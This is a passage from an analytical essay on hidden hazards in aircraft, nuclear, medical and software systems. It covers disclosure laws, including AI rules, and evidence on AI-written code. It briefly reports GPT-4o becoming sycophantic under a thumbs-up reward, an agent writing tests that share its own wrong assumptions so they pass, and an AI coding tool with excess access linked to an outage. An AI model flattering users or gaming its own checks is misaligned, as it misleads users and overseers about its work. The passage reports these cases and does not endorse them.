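The Therac-25 case moved from one group to another between accidents. Nobody knew about the software faults at first, but AECL later failed to tell other hospitals about the Hamilton overdose, which they could have acted on even without knowing the cause. A rule about informing the FAA would not have helped Boeing's chief project engineer, who lacked facts that his colleagues had.

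The GPT-4o update fits none of the four groups neatly, because the testers' impressions gave OpenAI something to investigate but little to disclose.

### The Chemical Safety Board's 167 accidents

Ten well-documented cases cannot show how often somebody already knows about a hazard. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) gives a broader count for the American chemical industry. It covers 167 serious accidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. In more than 90% of the accidents, publicly available literature already described the hazard.

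The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports. It counted only accidents with serious consequences, such as injuries, evacuations or major damage, and excluded transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacturing and the military. For each accident, staff recorded whether knowledge of the chemical reaction was available in the open literature, which is what "documented" means in the board's *Incident Data* (2003).

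This finding is weaker than it sounds. A slide from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the public information as "necessary to have prevented the incident", but knowing about a reaction is not always enough to prevent it. In 1999 a supervisor at a Michigan leather company mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for another chemical and had it unloaded into the wrong tank. The mixture gave off a toxic gas that killed the truck driver. Even if the supervisor had read in a handbook that the two chemicals should not be mixed, he would not have known that one of them was in the truck.

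The board could not determine the type of reaction in about 38 of the 167 accidents (23%). If the literature covered more than 90% of the 167, it missed at most 16. So at least 22 accidents counted as documented even though the board could not identify the type of reaction, perhaps because staff judged by the chemicals involved. The board had information about causes for only 37 accidents, and just one of those involved a previously unknown hazard. It warned against drawing statistical conclusions about how often such accidents happen, because near misses and less severe accidents were hard to find.

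Even so, other evidence suggests that companies often fail to use public knowledge. In more than 60% of the 37 accidents, companies had not properly identified or evaluated the hazards. When the board surveyed companies about their practices, five of nine considered computer tools for predicting dangerous reactions "not valuable". In 1999, a tank of hydroxylamine exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania during the company's first full-scale batch, killing five people. The danger was known, but the company had not adequately accounted for it in the plant's design or the operators' instructions.

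The 90% figure probably does not apply to software or aircraft. Two chemicals react the same way under the same conditions in any factory, so a handbook can warn every company about a reaction that caused an accident at one. The counter that returned to zero in the Therac-25 was part of one company's program, so no published source could have described it before somebody found it.

The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the hazard. Programmers had long known that a number can become too large for the memory set aside for it. By the board's method, the Ariane 5 failure and the second Yakima overdose might both count as documented. That would raise the figure for software without helping anyone find a particular fault.

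### Failures of foresight

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, thought that disasters usually follow warnings that organisations fail to notice. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976), he examined public inquiries into three disasters and described an "incubation" stage, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate unnoticed until a final event sets off the disaster. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists several reasons people miss such events: they hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, are reluctant to fear the worst, or concentrate on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one.

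Turner's theory fits most of the cases in the table well. The switch that AECL suspected after the Hamilton overdose was a decoy, and the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer who waited nine months for a reply from Babcock & Wilcox was an outsider. The theory works less well for Qantas 72, where the only known earlier failure of that kind had looked like an ordinary fault. It also explains less about people who notice a hazard and keep quiet, although Turner recognised that powerful organisations can decide which hazards count.

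### Normal accidents

Perrow believed that some accidents have no usable warnings. He called them normal accidents, meaning that they are inevitable rather than common. As the sociologist John Downer explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), a system with millions of interacting parts offers so many chances for a billion-to-one combination of small failures that one will eventually occur. The risk is greatest where parts interact in unfamiliar ways, which Perrow called complexity, and where trouble spreads too fast for people to intervene, which he called tight coupling.

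Perrow's main example of a normal accident, Three Mile Island, is a doubtful one. As Downer points out, a normal accident should almost never recur, because it depends on such an unlikely coincidence. But much the same sequence had begun at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, and people can learn from a pattern that recurs. Perrow himself called Three Mile Island "almost a simulation of two previous accidents at other plants".

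Qantas 72 fits Perrow's theory better, because a rare instrument fault coincided with a gap in the filter and the aircraft dived before the pilots could intervene. But the ATSB thought systematic testing could probably have found the gap. Ariane 5 was lost through an unexpected interaction, but no part had broken, so it does not match Perrow's account of small failures combining.

### Epistemic accidents

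Downer proposes another kind of unavoidable accident, the epistemic accident, which happens because an engineering assumption that was reasonable at the time turns out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died.

Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a crack would open only a small flap and release the pressure safely. The company had pressurised and depressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, poorly bonded and flown in salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of the aircraft's rivets joined into one too long for the design to contain. Boeing had based both the design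 and the test on the belief that the number of pressure cycles mattered most, so the test did not reveal the mistake.

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), Downer argues that such accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain. This does not strictly follow, since every accident so far could have come from a belief that a more careful engineer would have questioned. But it would be surprising if careful engineers had never made a reasonable mistake that caused an accident. Downer also expects these accidents to be more common in innovative designs, and to recur until engineers correct the false belief behind them.

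None of the accidents in the table is a clear example. Qantas 72 comes closest, because Airbus both designed and tested the system on the assumption that one unit would not send many spikes in a single flight. But that was a gap in the analysis of one system, not an error in the aeronautical knowledge of the day. ATR's designers wrongly assumed that extra power could not harm a failed engine, but people already knew that it could harm a surging one. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer himself attributes the 737 MAX crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings".

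Thompson's tone circuit is a better match because digital models of the chip could not reproduce its behaviour. However, it never harmed anyone. Downer acknowledges that companies might use his idea to escape blame, but the accidents in the table give little support to that defence.

### The problem of hindsight

The last column of the table is easy to fill in now that everyone knows what went wrong. Perrow raised this objection about the warnings that preceded Three Mile Island. American utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, in addition to the memos and circulars within the industry. One engineer's memo stood out only after the accident. Perrow later added, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, that investigators examine only systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't fail. Other companies may have ignored equally worrying memos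 without having an accident.

Suppose that two of those 2,000 reports describe a danger that will lead to an accident, and that a reader recognises both but also wrongly picks out 5% of the rest. That leaves 102 reports to follow up, of which only two matter. A busy engineer might understandably let one of those two drop. But a national regulator can handle 102 investigations a year, and according to Perrow the NRC had no reasonable system for analysing the reports. The difficulty of picking out the important reports beforehand therefore excuses the individuals more than it excuses the NRC.

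Perrow also doubted that operators could remember a warning for years and recall it instantly in an emergency. This is a good reason to change the equipment or the emergency procedure instead of sending another circular.

It is fairer to judge a warning by what its author wrote before the accident. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer based his concern on a real incident and asked for an inexpensive change. The 1984 letter about Chernobyl's control rods was much milder, so its readers had less reason for alarm. The number of competing reports also matters. AECL had so few Therac-25s in use that a report of an overdose could hardly have been lost among thousands.

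## Legal duties to tell certifiers and operators what a system does

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the 737 MAX crashes. Airliner makers already had to submit safety analyses and report many kinds of defect. The act also required them to describe certain systems to the FAA, and it required the FAA to ensure that pilots' manuals describe some of those systems.

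The duty applies to any company that holds or seeks a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, for a large passenger aircraft. Under section 44704(e) of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2023), the FAA must require five kinds of information:

- how a system works and fails, if it can control the aircraft or change its path or speed without a command from the crew
- how the autopilot and autothrottle work and fail, and how they show the crew which mode they are in
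- any failure or operating condition that the maker expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of the systems in the first two items, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

MCAS fits the first and fourth items. The manuals must explain how systems under the first item operate and what the crew should do if one of those systems does not work properly.

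A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on the company's behalf, a provision that seems written with Boeing's chief technical pilot in mind. The fine is small compared with what was at stake, since extra pilot training would have cost Boeing $1 million per aircraft under its contract with Southwest.

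Boeing might have faced a larger penalty under a separate provision, which allows up to $1 million for each aircraft that a maker knowingly presents for approval when it does not match the certified design. Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it discovered that the "AOA DISAGREE" message, part of the certified design, did not work on most of them.

### The FAA's unfinished rule

Congress left the form and timing of the disclosures to the FAA, which published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that January. An applicant would have to submit the information within a year of applying, or six months before it hoped to receive the certificate, whichever came first. After that, it would have three business days to report any discovery or design change that materially altered what it had submitted. The applicant would have to send all of this to the FAA itself, not to company employees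 authorised to act for the agency.

Companies with existing certificates would have 90 days to submit anything they knew and had not already disclosed. They would not have to re-examine old designs or interview former employees. But the proposal counts something as known if any current manager or any employee involved in certification knows it. Under that definition, Boeing could not have excused itself by saying that its chief project engineer did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor, because other people at the company knew.

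The proposal is weak on older aircraft. It would count information as disclosed if a company had already given it to its own unit acting for the FAA, so the company could satisfy the rule even if the information had never left the company.

Two industry associations asked for 90 more days to comment. The FAA gave them 45, according to its *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2024). No final version appears in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), a list updated in September. The list covers only recent items, so it may omit a final version, but the FAA still seems not to have issued the detailed rule almost six years after the act. In the meantime, the FAA can ask for the information in individual projects.

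### Whether the duties would have exposed MCAS

Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS on Wednesday 30 March 2016. Under the proposed rule, the FAA should have heard about it by Monday 4 April.

It is less certain that the right people at the FAA would have heard. Boeing did tell the airworthiness staff that MCAS's speed range had grown, but the training officials did not know. Boeing might have met a duty to inform "the FAA" without telling them. Another section of the act deals with this problem more directly. It required the FAA to write rules within two years under which staff from both the certification branch and the flight standards branch, which includes the training officials, would review each important safety assessment. Makers would have to update the assessment after every significant design change, use realistic pilot response times, and hand over the data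 and assumptions behind it. That data ought to include the simulator result that Boeing was not required to share, in which a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond.

The duty concerning manuals would have been the most reliable of these duties for Lion Air 610, because it does not depend on one FAA office passing a message to another. It would have done little for Ethiopian 302, because Boeing had explained MCAS to airlines before that flight. The act requires a procedure for responding to a malfunction, but the procedure also has to work at the speed and altitude where the crew needs it.

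The same duties apply differently to the other two aircraft whose protective functions surprised their pilots. McDonnell Douglas would have had to describe Automatic Thrust Restoration, but it had already done so in manuals that SAS overlooked, and nobody had realised that a surge could trigger the function. The LEAP-1B's load reduction device neither steers the aircraft nor sets its speed, so Boeing would have had to disclose the smoke only if it expected a hazardous outcome. Because this duty depends on the maker's own judgement of severity, it will miss hazards that the maker underestimates, and Boeing's review board had decided after the Havana flight that the smoke was not a safety concern.

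### Latent failures and assumptions about pilots

The FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September of that year, deals with what FAA guidance calls latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. For example, a backup part may break and stay broken for months because the main part is still working, which leaves the aircraft one fault away from disaster.

The rule tells makers to eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, or else to shorten the time they can go unnoticed. It exempts systems that would meet the safety targets even if the latent failure had already happened. Where two failures could together destroy the aircraft and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the maker must show that adding further protection is impractical. It must also show that the latent failures that could combine with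 any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and that once a latent failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", which in FAA guidance means at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

A design that only just met both numerical limits would have a combined probability of

1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100,000,000 per flight hour

This is ten times the usual limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. The maker must also meet that limit, so it cannot use the full allowance on both.

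These calculations concern parts that stop working as intended. The guidance accompanying the rule does not count errors as failures, so the calculations leave out a design mistake until it makes something fail. The A330's filter had not failed before Qantas 72, and neither had MCAS before Lion Air 610. Another clause comes closer to addressing hidden features. It requires that even equipment an aircraft does not need for safe operation must not endanger it when "functioning normally or abnormally". A similar rule would have given Ariane 5's engineers a reason to question an alignment calculation that served no purpose in flight.

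The rule covers pilots less fully than Congress wanted. The revised section on systems and equipment sets no pilot reaction time and does not require manufacturers to show that the times they assume are realistic. The accompanying guidance responds to an NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions, but it describes an acceptable way to comply that manufacturers are not required to follow.

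The FAA made a small but more important change to the wording on what crews should be told. Its draft said the applicant must provide information about unsafe operating conditions. Canada's regulator pointed out that a company could read this as permission to supply a document or a training course, so the final version requires the aircraft and its systems to provide the information in time for the crew to act. That wording would make it harder for a designer to justify a cockpit like flight 447's, where the screen listed the consequences of the blocked probes but showed no message about the speed measurements.

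### Nuclear suppliers

Since 1977, Part 21 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations has placed duties on suppliers as well as on the companies that run nuclear plants. A firm that discovers that a safety-related part departs from its specification normally has 60 days to evaluate the departure. If the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the firm must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing. A supplier that can't carry out the evaluation must tell its customers, who may be able to do it. Directors and officers who knowingly and consciously fail to notify the NRC can be fined personally.

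The evaluation requirement is valuable because it prevents a firm from setting aside a doubtful finding without assessing it. The rule was in force when the Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote his memo in early 1978, but the utilities never received his warning. This was partly because he was describing a reading that operators misunderstood rather than a part that departed from its specification. The plant also did not class the relief valve as safety-related.

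### Medical devices and software of unknown origin

A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration to clear a device containing software has to document the software. In its 2023 guidance, the agency asks for requirements, a diagram of the architecture, a risk file, test results and a list of known faults that the maker has not fixed. It asks for more detailed design and test documents if the software could contribute to death or serious injury. AECL would have struggled to provide all this for the Therac-25, because it produced little documentation for the machine.

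Many medical device makers follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software. It has no penalties of its own, but regulators accept it as evidence of sound practice. Its category "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, covers general-purpose software not written for medical use and older software without adequate development records. A maker that uses such software must identify it, specify what it has to do and what hardware it needs, and consider how its failure could harm a patient. For the more dangerous classes of device, the maker must also check any published list of the software's known faults.

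The routines that AECL carried over from the Therac-20 would probably have belonged in this category. If AECL had been required to identify them, its quality assurance manager would have known about them, and someone answering the question about hardware might have found the Therac-20's protective circuits. But no list of faults would have included the editing error, because everyone had taken its effects for blown fuses.

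Rules on reporting accidents would have helped more. Manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days when they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, a duty that Congress created only in 1990. The FDA publishes many of these reports. If a physicist at Yakima or Tyler had been able to look up the Hamilton overdose, they would have had good reason to doubt AECL's assurance that there had been no others, even without knowing about the software.

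### Duties on AI developers

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed duties to describe an AI system. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, Article 11 requires the provider to write a technical file before putting the system on the market. The contents, listed in Annex IV, include the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, how the provider tested it, and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. Authorities can ask to see the file. For most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, the provider checks its own compliance, so no outsider has to read the file before the system is used.

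Article 13 requires providers to give instructions to the organisations that will use the system. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that could create a risk. The word "foreseeable" extends the duty to dangers that the provider missed but a careful one would have found.

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, must keep documentation for the EU's AI Office and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Fines for breaching either set of duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the limit can be lower for smaller companies.

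American states have concentrated on safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks.

| Law | Main disclosure duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Technical file for authorities, instructions for users | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | The same | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |
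| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, and a report with each new model | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

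A framework describes the company's procedures. Nobody would have learned from it that GPT-4o had begun to flatter people, just as a pilot would not have learned about MCAS from a description of Boeing's certification process. California also requires a report on each new model, but the required contents are mostly facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The largest developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Sycophancy would not have met that definition. The maximum fine is $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York.

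The documentation the EU requires would have come closer to revealing the flattery. It must include what a model is designed to optimise, so OpenAI would have had to record its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. A perceptive reader might have guessed that this would encourage flattery. But the flattery was not a design choice, and OpenAI could not have documented it until someone had measured it.

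### What the maker does not know

In every field, a duty to disclose covers only what the maker knows or what some other duty obliges it to find out. Airbus would have had to give the FAA its safety assessment of the A330's flight controls, but that assessment would not have included the gap in the filter. A certifier could have studied all 2,000 pages and learned only that Airbus believed the filter could handle spikes. On Ariane 5, separate teams could have fully disclosed the 16-bit limit and the rocket's speed, but someone would still have had to compare the two.

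Penalties for "knowing" violations can discourage testing, since a company that never runs a test that might reveal a problem has nothing to report. Legislators can counter this by requiring companies to look for problems, as with the 60-day evaluation in nuclear law and the safety assessment in aviation. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended another such duty to aircraft manufacturers, requiring them to run a formal system for finding and controlling hazards. These duties shift the argument from what a company knew to how hard it looked. They would have been most useful for Qantas 72, though a regulator would have had to specify a systematic test of the redesigned filter or rely on Airbus to think of it.

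### Objections to disclosure

Manufacturers worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets. This is a serious concern for source code, but most of these duties involve telling a regulator in confidence, and US freedom of information law exempts confidential business information. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* also bars the FAA from publishing certain safety reports, including those that companies submit voluntarily. California lets AI developers redact trade secrets if they explain the nature of the redactions. Pilots need much less detail than a competitor would want, and a warning such as "This system may repeatedly lower the nose if one sensor reads too high" reveals very little about the engineering.

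The length of manuals is a harder problem because pages may go unread, as happened at SAS. Article 13 of the EU act requires instructions to be both concise and complete, which is difficult for a complicated system. The American act handles this better by requiring descriptions only of systems that act without the crew's command. Even so, the proposed rule would require "all" design and operational details of such systems to go to the FAA, which could give its engineers too much to read. The agency says it means only details relevant to how a system functions, fails or suits its operators.

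Critics also fear that companies will produce the documents and change nothing else. The FAA's proposal in the Federal Register gives this fear some support, since the agency expected the proposal to cost little because manufacturers already submit much of the information. Chernobyl's regulators had approved documents even though they lacked a required list of departures from the safety rules. The best reply is that the way information is presented can matter. The JATR panel found that information about MCAS was scattered across several certification documents, and the 2020 act directed the FAA to require a single document at the start of each project listing every new system and planned change known at the time. Boeing could still have described MCAS in that document as an addition to Speed Trim, so the list works only if an FAA engineer has the time and expertise to ask what each entry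 does.

### Whether disclosure has changed outcomes

There is little direct evidence that these laws prevent accidents. The aviation rule is apparently unfinished, the EU's duties on high-risk systems have not started, and the state AI laws are new or not yet in force. The nuclear and medical duties are much older, but they were introduced alongside better training, new equipment and stricter inspection, so their effect is hard to isolate. The number of reports that companies file is also weak evidence, since it could rise because there are more hazards or because companies are reporting them more honestly.

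The clearest evidence comes from individual cases. Airbus's instruction after Qantas 72 probably helped the crew who met the same fault in December 2008, though their flight might have ended safely without it, as another had in 2006. Boeing's explanation of MCAS did not prevent the crash of Ethiopian 302. The Airbus instruction required one simple action, while the Ethiopian crew had to carry out several steps in the right order.

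## Whether AI-designed systems would hide more hazards than human-designed ones

Disclosure laws cannot make anyone report a feature that nobody has noticed. As AI takes over more design work, the number of such features could rise or fall, depending partly on whether one counts them per system or in total. AI could reduce the number of hidden hazards in a single aircraft, which is what a passenger cares about, while still increasing the total across everything in use, which a regulator has to worry about.

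Nearly all the evidence so far concerns software. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for aircraft or reactors designed by AI.

### A model with four terms

A rough count of the hidden hazards that end in harm multiplies four terms:

H = N × u × h × m

- N is the number of features in the finished designs.
- u is the share of those features that nobody knows about when the design is finished.
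- h is the share of the unknown features that are hazardous.
- m is the share of those hazards that nobody catches, in testing or in service, before they do harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that people design 10,000 features. Nobody knows about 10% of them, 2% of the unknown ones are hazardous, and half of those hazards go uncaught:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10

Now suppose that AI produces ten times as many features and leaves only half as large a share unknown:

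100,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 50

Each AI-designed feature is half as likely to end in harm, yet there are five times as many hidden hazards. The number per system depends on where the extra features go. Each system has half as many hazards as before if the features are spread over ten times as many systems of the same size, but five times as many if the same number of systems each become ten times larger. To keep the total at 10, the product of the three shares would have to fall tenfold, for example with u dropping from 10% to 2% and m from 50% to 25%.

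The model underestimates the hazards in large systems because it treats features separately. On Ariane 5, the danger came from combining a 16-bit limit with a faster rocket. A system with 100 features has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 1,000 features has 499,500, about a hundred times as many. The model also counts hazards rather than injuries, so it gives a fault in one laboratory instrument the same weight as a fault in every phone.

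### Review, reasons and shared blind spots

AI-designed systems may hide more hazards because AI can produce designs faster than people can read them. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies, who said that 35% of AI-generated code reached customers before their teams fully understood it. Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools, and the article gives no comparable figure for human-written code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that some people relied on AI so much that they had stopped reviewing the code at all. If this is common, u will rise along with N.

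There may also be nobody to ask why a feature is there, as with Thompson's evolved circuit. A language model can give reasons for a feature it designed, but without a saved record of the original work, its later explanation may be only a plausible reconstruction.

Even explanations written at the time can be wrong. *Specula* (2026), which describes a system for checking software with AI agents, reports that when AI writes a formal model of an existing program, the model often misrepresents it. Such models include sequences of events that never happen in the program and leave out important ones that do. An engineer who tested the model instead of the program could miss a hazard.

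Finally, AI testers may share the designer's blind spots. Philipp (2026) warns in *The Prover Is the Judge* that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both, so the tests pass. This would raise m. Human teams have had this problem too, as when Airbus's designers and testers worked from the same list of known failures. But a company can hire a human tester with a different background, whereas a second AI model may have learned from much the same text as the first.

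### How well people understand code that AI wrote for them

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how people's ability to find faults in code changes when they don't write it themselves. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with help from a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted small faults in the first two pieces and in a prepared solution for the third, and asked the participants to find them. The participants had not known beforehand that they would be asked to do this.

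| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants therefore missed 20% of the faults in code written with the model and 11.5% of those in their own code. This is relevant to u because a designer who understands the code has the first chance to notice what it does. Many participants were unaware of the difference, as 18 of 33 had rated their understanding of both pieces equally before the search.

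The last row probably matters more for the future. In this experiment a person prompted the model, read its answer and made it work. If an agent designs a whole system unattended, every human reader starts with code they have never seen. Oertel and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues, in which students who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot. Engineers who inherit a colleague's program also start with unfamiliar code, but the colleague would have known it well, and no person has that knowledge of a system an agent designed alone.

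Participants searched single methods soon after writing them, and the planted faults were simple, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The chat model, Qwen3-32B, was also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A better model would leave fewer faults to find, but it would not necessarily help anyone understand the code. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) studied people extending an existing program with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension.

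### Comparing AI-written code with human-written code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made the largest direct comparison in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They collected 787,562 functions (small units of a program) that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had AI models write their own version of each from its description. Automatic scanners then searched every version for defects and security weaknesses. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security warning.

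| Author | Python | Java | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI models | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

People did best in Python and Java, but in C they had the most warnings in total, largely because they made more of the memory errors that C is known for. No group consistently had the fewest ordinary defects. In Python, 55% of the human functions had at least one, compared with 39% for OpenAI's model and 62% for Qwen.

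The result for C depends on whether warnings are counted per function or per line. The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones in all three languages, and less than half as long in C. Dividing the warnings by the average function length gives about 8 per 1,000 lines for human C and between 11 and 25 for the three models. Counting by function is fairer if the shorter version does the same job. Improta and colleagues think it often does not, because the models leave out error handling and unusual cases. A missing check can be a hazard even though it does not increase N.

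Several other differences make the comparison uneven:

- The models saw only a description and the function's opening line, while the human authors knew the program around it and may have revised the code for years.
- A scanner's warning is often a matter of style. Nearly half of the defects in the human Python came from one naming convention that programmers frequently ignore on purpose.
- Scanners cannot judge code they can't read, and 16% of Qwen's C functions were empty or malformed.
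- The models are old by the standards of late 2026.

Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The scanners found defects in about two-thirds of its answers and security weaknesses in about one-third. These rates cannot be compared with those in the table, because the tasks were drawn from the most troublesome functions in the study.

The study relates mainly, and only loosely, to h, the share of features that are hazardous. Anyone who runs the scanner can see its warnings, so the figures are little evidence about u. The study also found that code from different AI models was statistically closer to other AI code than to human code, which is more relevant to hidden hazards. All three model families also tended to declare inputs that the function never used. This similarity in style is a reason not to count a second model as an independent tester, though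 it does not prove that the models would overlook the same dangers.

### Outages after AI-assisted changes

An outage is a hidden hazard that has already done harm, so in principle outages measure H directly, but people disagree about their causes.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, including one that lasted six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" tied to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

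A similar dispute followed a disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* links the disruption to Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon sells. Amazon blamed a person who had set access permissions wrongly, and said the disruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon has an interest in giving that answer, but both accounts could be partly true, since a tool with too much access can do damage that a restricted one could not.

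In the Undo survey, 81% of the engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. "Linked to" could cover almost anything, and large companies also have outages without AI. A useful comparison would need the number of outages per thousand changes, separately for changes made by people and by AI, which none of these sources gives.

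Ordinary automation and software updates also cause large outages. In October 2025, a race condition, the same kind of timing fault that injured patients in Tyler, brought down much of AWS. Hall (2026) points out in *AI code quality* that the fault was in the automated management of network addresses, not in AI-written code.

A Microsoft 365 outage affected 74 countries in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces it to a defect in a July update. The defect had no noticeable effect for more than three months. Then Teams traffic shifted while capacity was reduced, and over 80% of the affected gateway servers stopped responding, according to Lacsina, in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code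 Faster Than We Can Read It*, treats the outage as a failure of software that people wrote and reviewed in the traditional way. That may be right, but Microsoft's statement does not rule out that a programmer used AI when writing the July update.

### Old faults in software that people wrote

The argument that AI-designed systems would hide fewer hazards is that AI can do work engineers rarely have time for. It can record every design decision as it is made, whereas the Ariane code contained no explanation of why the variable BH was unprotected. It can also test without getting tired, as in the 11,648 audits of language models with planted behaviours. And AI designs should be compared with the systems people actually build, which contain many undiscovered faults.

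Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain a flaw in FFmpeg that automated tools had missed for 16 years. The program divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. The slice counter had 32 bits, but each table entry had only 16, and the table also used 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real frames have a handful of slices, so this did no harm. But if somebody built a frame with 65,536 slices, the program would mistake a block that did not exist for part of slice 65,535 and write outside its own memory.

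As on Ariane 5, the number caused no problem until it grew larger than anyone had expected. Random test videos were very unlikely to contain such a frame, but an AI model that read the code could work out what the frame needed and construct one.

The 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It combined a normally harmless missing check with code that seemed impossible to reach, because one number would have to be both too low and too high. An arithmetic overflow made both true at once, which let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

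By 2 November 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to a public tally by Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs, about 12% of the number reported.

These results are relevant to m because a fault that someone finds and repairs in time does no harm. They also suggest that u has never been small for human-written software. Neither term can be estimated from them, since nobody knows how many faults the models missed. The results also give no reason to prefer AI as a designer, because the same models can search a program whoever wrote it. People could go on designing systems and use AI only to test them.

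AI is also best at finding faults that produce a clear signal. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. A simulator running MCAS would have had no comparable error to report, because MCAS was designed to lower the nose.

Repairs are now the slow part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that some maintainers had asked for fewer reports because they needed time to write fixes. Hurried repairs can also introduce new faults, as the redesign of the A330's filter did. In November 2026, several large American banks and a communications system at the National Security Agency suffered outages. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had helped to uncover. A software executive told Forlini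 that the person who approves such a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. So a search that lowers m can raise N and u again if nobody has time to test the resulting patches.

### What a proof covers

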